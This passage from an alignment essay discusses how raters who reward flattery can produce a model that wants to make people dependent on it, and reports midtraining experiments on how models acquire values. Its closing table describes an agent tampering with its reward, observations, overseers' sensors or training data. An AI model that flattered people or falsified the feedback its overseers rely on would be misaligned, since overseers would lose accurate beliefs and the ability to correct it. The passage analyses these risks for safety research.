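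*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that even honest raters can reinforce the wrong values. If they give higher scores to flattery, a system that sincerely wants to be nice will lose to one that also flatters. The resulting model might want both to be nice and to make people dependent on it. Unlike the model with the false rule about logarithms, it would not run into a failure that showed it which desire to drop. Depending on what it already valued, it might decide that it disliked flattering people or that it disliked being nice.

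Recent experiments give some support to both sides. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about how they should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Models given different documents could adopt different values even when their later training was identical, which fits the claim that ordinary feedback does not fully determine values. But the right documents also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, so developers had a way to constrain values further.

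OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results from a similar method. Training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected its behaviour in tests that resembled the training. In more realistic tests of conversations and agent tasks, the kind of document made little difference. Neither study tested what happens when a model can falsify the feedback.

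The answer depends largely on how long people can check the work themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and need help mainly because there is so much of it. After the Hugging Face incident, METR made heavy use of an AI model to read transcripts. This fits that description, but it also shows that volume alone can leave overseers relying on sensors they can't fully check.

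### Four cases compared

Tampering harms factual learning most when false readings remain after the agent no longer knows they are false. In the table below, the agent remembers its tampering and knows which readings it affected, except where false records enter later training. The values column describes a system still learning from reward or approval. An idealised agent with a fixed utility function would keep the same values in every row.

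| What the tampering alters | Agent's beliefs | Agent's values | Overseer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Stay accurate | Training reinforces whatever raised the reward, including the tampering | Stay accurate, unless the overseer judges success by the reward |
| Whole observation | Go out of date, but needn't become false | Training reinforces the tampering if the reward depends on the observation | Stay accurate if the overseer has separate sensors; become false if they share them |
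| Overseer's sensors | Stay accurate if the agent has its own sensors | Approval reinforces making the outcome look good | Become false, unless the overseer suspects tampering |
| Training data | Become false, unless other data expose the error | Shift towards whatever the false records reward | Become false if the overseer trusts the same records |
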